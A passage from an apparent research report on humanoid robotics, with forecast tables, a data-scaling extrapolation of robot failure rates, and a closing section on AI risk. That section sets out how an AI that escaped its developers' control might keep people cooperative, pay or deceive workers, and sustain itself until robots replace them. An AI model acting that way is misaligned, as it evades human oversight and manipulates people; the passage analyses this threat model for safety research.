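| Omdia | June 2026 | possibly more than 1 million a year worldwide by the early 2030s |
| Agility | September 2026 | about 800 of its new Digits in 2027, and up to 25,000 by 2035 |
| IDC | October 2026 | more than 750,000 a year worldwide by 2030 |
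| Elon Musk | October 2026 | at least a year before Tesla builds 20,000 Optimus robots a week, with sales to other companies from around the end of 2027 |
| Frontier AI labs, according to Robocurve | 2026 | general-purpose robotics by 2028 |

Robocurve doesn't name the labs or define "general-purpose". If the term means robots that can do new simple tasks on request, 2028 looks plausible, because success rates would only have to rise from 40 to 60 percent now to 90 percent. If it means robots that can do most physical jobs, two years is very unlikely to be enough.

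Musk's goal is for manufacturing, and it is very ambitious. At 20,000 robots a week, Tesla would build about a million a year, more than IDC expects from the whole world in 2030. AgiBot, the largest maker, had built 20,000 in total by September 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). However, Tesla has car factories it can convert, and it has already stopped making two car models in part of its California plant to make room for robot production.

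Agility, which has more experience of paid humanoid work than almost anyone, plans to take nine years to reach the number of robots that Musk hopes to build in nine days. Customers are also cautious. The logistics company GXO has agreed to take up to 1,000 of Apptronik's humanoids over four years, but only if trials succeed (Robotics & Automation News, *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*, 2026).

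Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* predicted more than 100,000 installed humanoids in total by 2027. Counterpoint now expects over 50,000 shipments in 2026, so the total should pass 100,000 in 2027 even if annual shipments stop growing. The same forecast said that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would account for 72 percent of installations in 2027. Their share was about 18 percent in early 2026, so that prediction will probably be wrong.

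Forecasters have generally underestimated how many robots would ship and overestimated how much useful work they would do. In April, IDC (2026) forecast 510,000 robot shipments for 2030, then raised that figure by nearly half within six months. In 2025, some investors told Brooks that humanoids would take over most human jobs within two years, and less than a year of that period now remains.

### A worked extrapolation

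None of these forecasts says how good the robots will be. Xiaomi's scaling tests allow a rough calculation, because the failure rate in unfamiliar places fell with the amount of pretraining data $D$ roughly as $D^{-0.3}$. Extending that curve to a million hours, the size of the largest collections in late 2026, gives a failure rate of about 7.5 percent. Call this $f_0$. If the data grows by a factor $g$ each year and the exponent $\alpha$ stays at 0.3, the failure rate after $t$ years is

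$$f(t)=f_0\,g^{-\alpha t},$$

and the time needed to reach a target $f^*$ is

$$t=\frac{\ln(f_0/f^*)}{\alpha\,\ln g}.$$

The shift test sets the target. If each task takes a minute, an eight-hour shift contains 480 tasks, and one failure per shift is a rate of about 0.2 percent. The last column of the table adds an assumption that practice on the job removes nine of every ten remaining failures, so pretraining only has to reach 2 percent. (That is optimistic, because Physical Intelligence's practice often removed only about half.)

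| Yearly growth in data | Years to 1% failure | Years to 0.2% failure | Years to 0.2% with practice on the job |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times | 2.9 | 5.2 | 1.9 |
| 3 times | 6.1 | 11.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 times | 9.7 | 17.4 | 6.4 |

Counting from the end of 2026, the dates run from late 2028 to 2044. The industry has managed tenfold growth since 2024. Growth will probably slow, because the industry has already taken the easy step from thousands of hours of robot data to a million hours of video.

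The date depends as much on the required reliability as on the growth rate. Lowering the target failure rate from 1 percent to 0.2 percent adds more than two years at the fastest growth and nearly eight at the slowest. With tenfold growth and a target of 1 percent, an exponent of 0.2 instead of 0.3 delays the date from late 2029 to 2031, and an exponent of 0.4 brings it forward to early 2029.

Some of these paths are too expensive to happen. Reaching 0.2 percent with pretraining alone would take about 180 billion hours of data, or about $18 trillion at $100 an hour. With practice on the job, about 80 million hours would be enough, or $8 billion. Large technology companies can afford that, so practice matters at least as much as further recording.

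The calculation also assumes that the curve keeps falling. If Brooks is right that some failures come from missing touch, the curve will level off at a failure rate that more video can't reduce. For example, if 5 percent of attempts fail because the robot can't feel what it is holding, and practice with the same sensors eliminates nine tenths of those failures, the rate stays at 0.5 percent and the robot never passes the shift test. Better sensors could lower that rate, but developers would then have to collect much of the data again.

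The formula leaves out speed, cost and wear, and Xiaomi's four household tasks are a tiny sample of physical work. The table is best read as a guess at when robots could work a shift of fairly simple tasks in an unfamiliar place. Robots in prepared factories will reach that point earlier, and a few arguably already have.

Doing most physical jobs also takes a lot of robots. Assuming companies ship 50,000 in 2026 and no robot wears out, the total would pass 100 million in 2033 if shipments triple every year, in 2036 if they double, and in 2043 if they grow by half. IDC's forecast for 2030 implies that shipments will roughly double each year. Even if each robot did the work of three people, 100 million of them would replace less than a tenth of the world's roughly 3.6 billion workers.

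### Would advanced AI still need human hands?

The timing matters because AI may learn to do most work on a computer years before it can do most work with its hands. In that period, physical work would limit how much the economy could grow. Suppose a share $p$ of the time needed for a project, such as a new power plant, is physical work that goes no faster than before, and AI makes the rest $s$ times as fast. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

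$$\frac{1}{p+(1-p)/s}.$$

If physical work takes half of the time, even instant planning and design would only double the speed. If it takes 80 percent, the gain is at most 25 percent. These limits are not absolute, because AI could also speed up the physical work without robots by giving people better instructions and schedules.

Robots that can build robots could multiply quickly. If the whole $29,600 price of an average humanoid were wages at $10 an hour, making one would take about 3,000 hours of work, from mining to final assembly. A robot that worked 6,000 hours a year at human speed could then build two more each year, and the population would double about every four months. The research group Forethought calls growth of this kind an industrial explosion. The real doubling time would be longer, because mines, machine tools and chip factories would have to multiply too, and those take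 much longer to build. Robots that can only carry totes and load sheet metal can't produce this kind of growth, which is why the step from some physical jobs to nearly all of them could matter more than all the earlier steps.

For AI risk, the main question is how long people will be able to stop an AI system by refusing to work. A system that escaped its developers' control would still depend on people to make its chips, repair its data centers and operate its power plants, so it would eventually stop without them. If it aimed to keep running, it would therefore have a reason to keep people alive and cooperative until robots could replace them.

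That protection is weaker than it sounds. An AI system could pay people to do physical work, or deceive them about its purpose, and most workers wouldn't know who was behind the request. It could also do serious damage through computer networks alone. To keep existing data centers and power plants running, it would need robots that could do only a small share of all physical work. Replacing the chips is much harder, because making them depends on thousands of specialized suppliers. An AI system with robots that could only maintain what already exists might last for years, until its hardware wore out.

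Slower progress in robotics would give people more time to find out whether advanced AI can be trusted while it still depends on them. It would also leave dangerous or exhausting work to people for longer, and delay help for aging societies that are short of workers. Researchers could track how close that dependence is to ending more directly by measuring the share of the work in making robots, chips and electricity that still needs a person, and how quickly it falls. The shipment counts and published success rates don't measure this.
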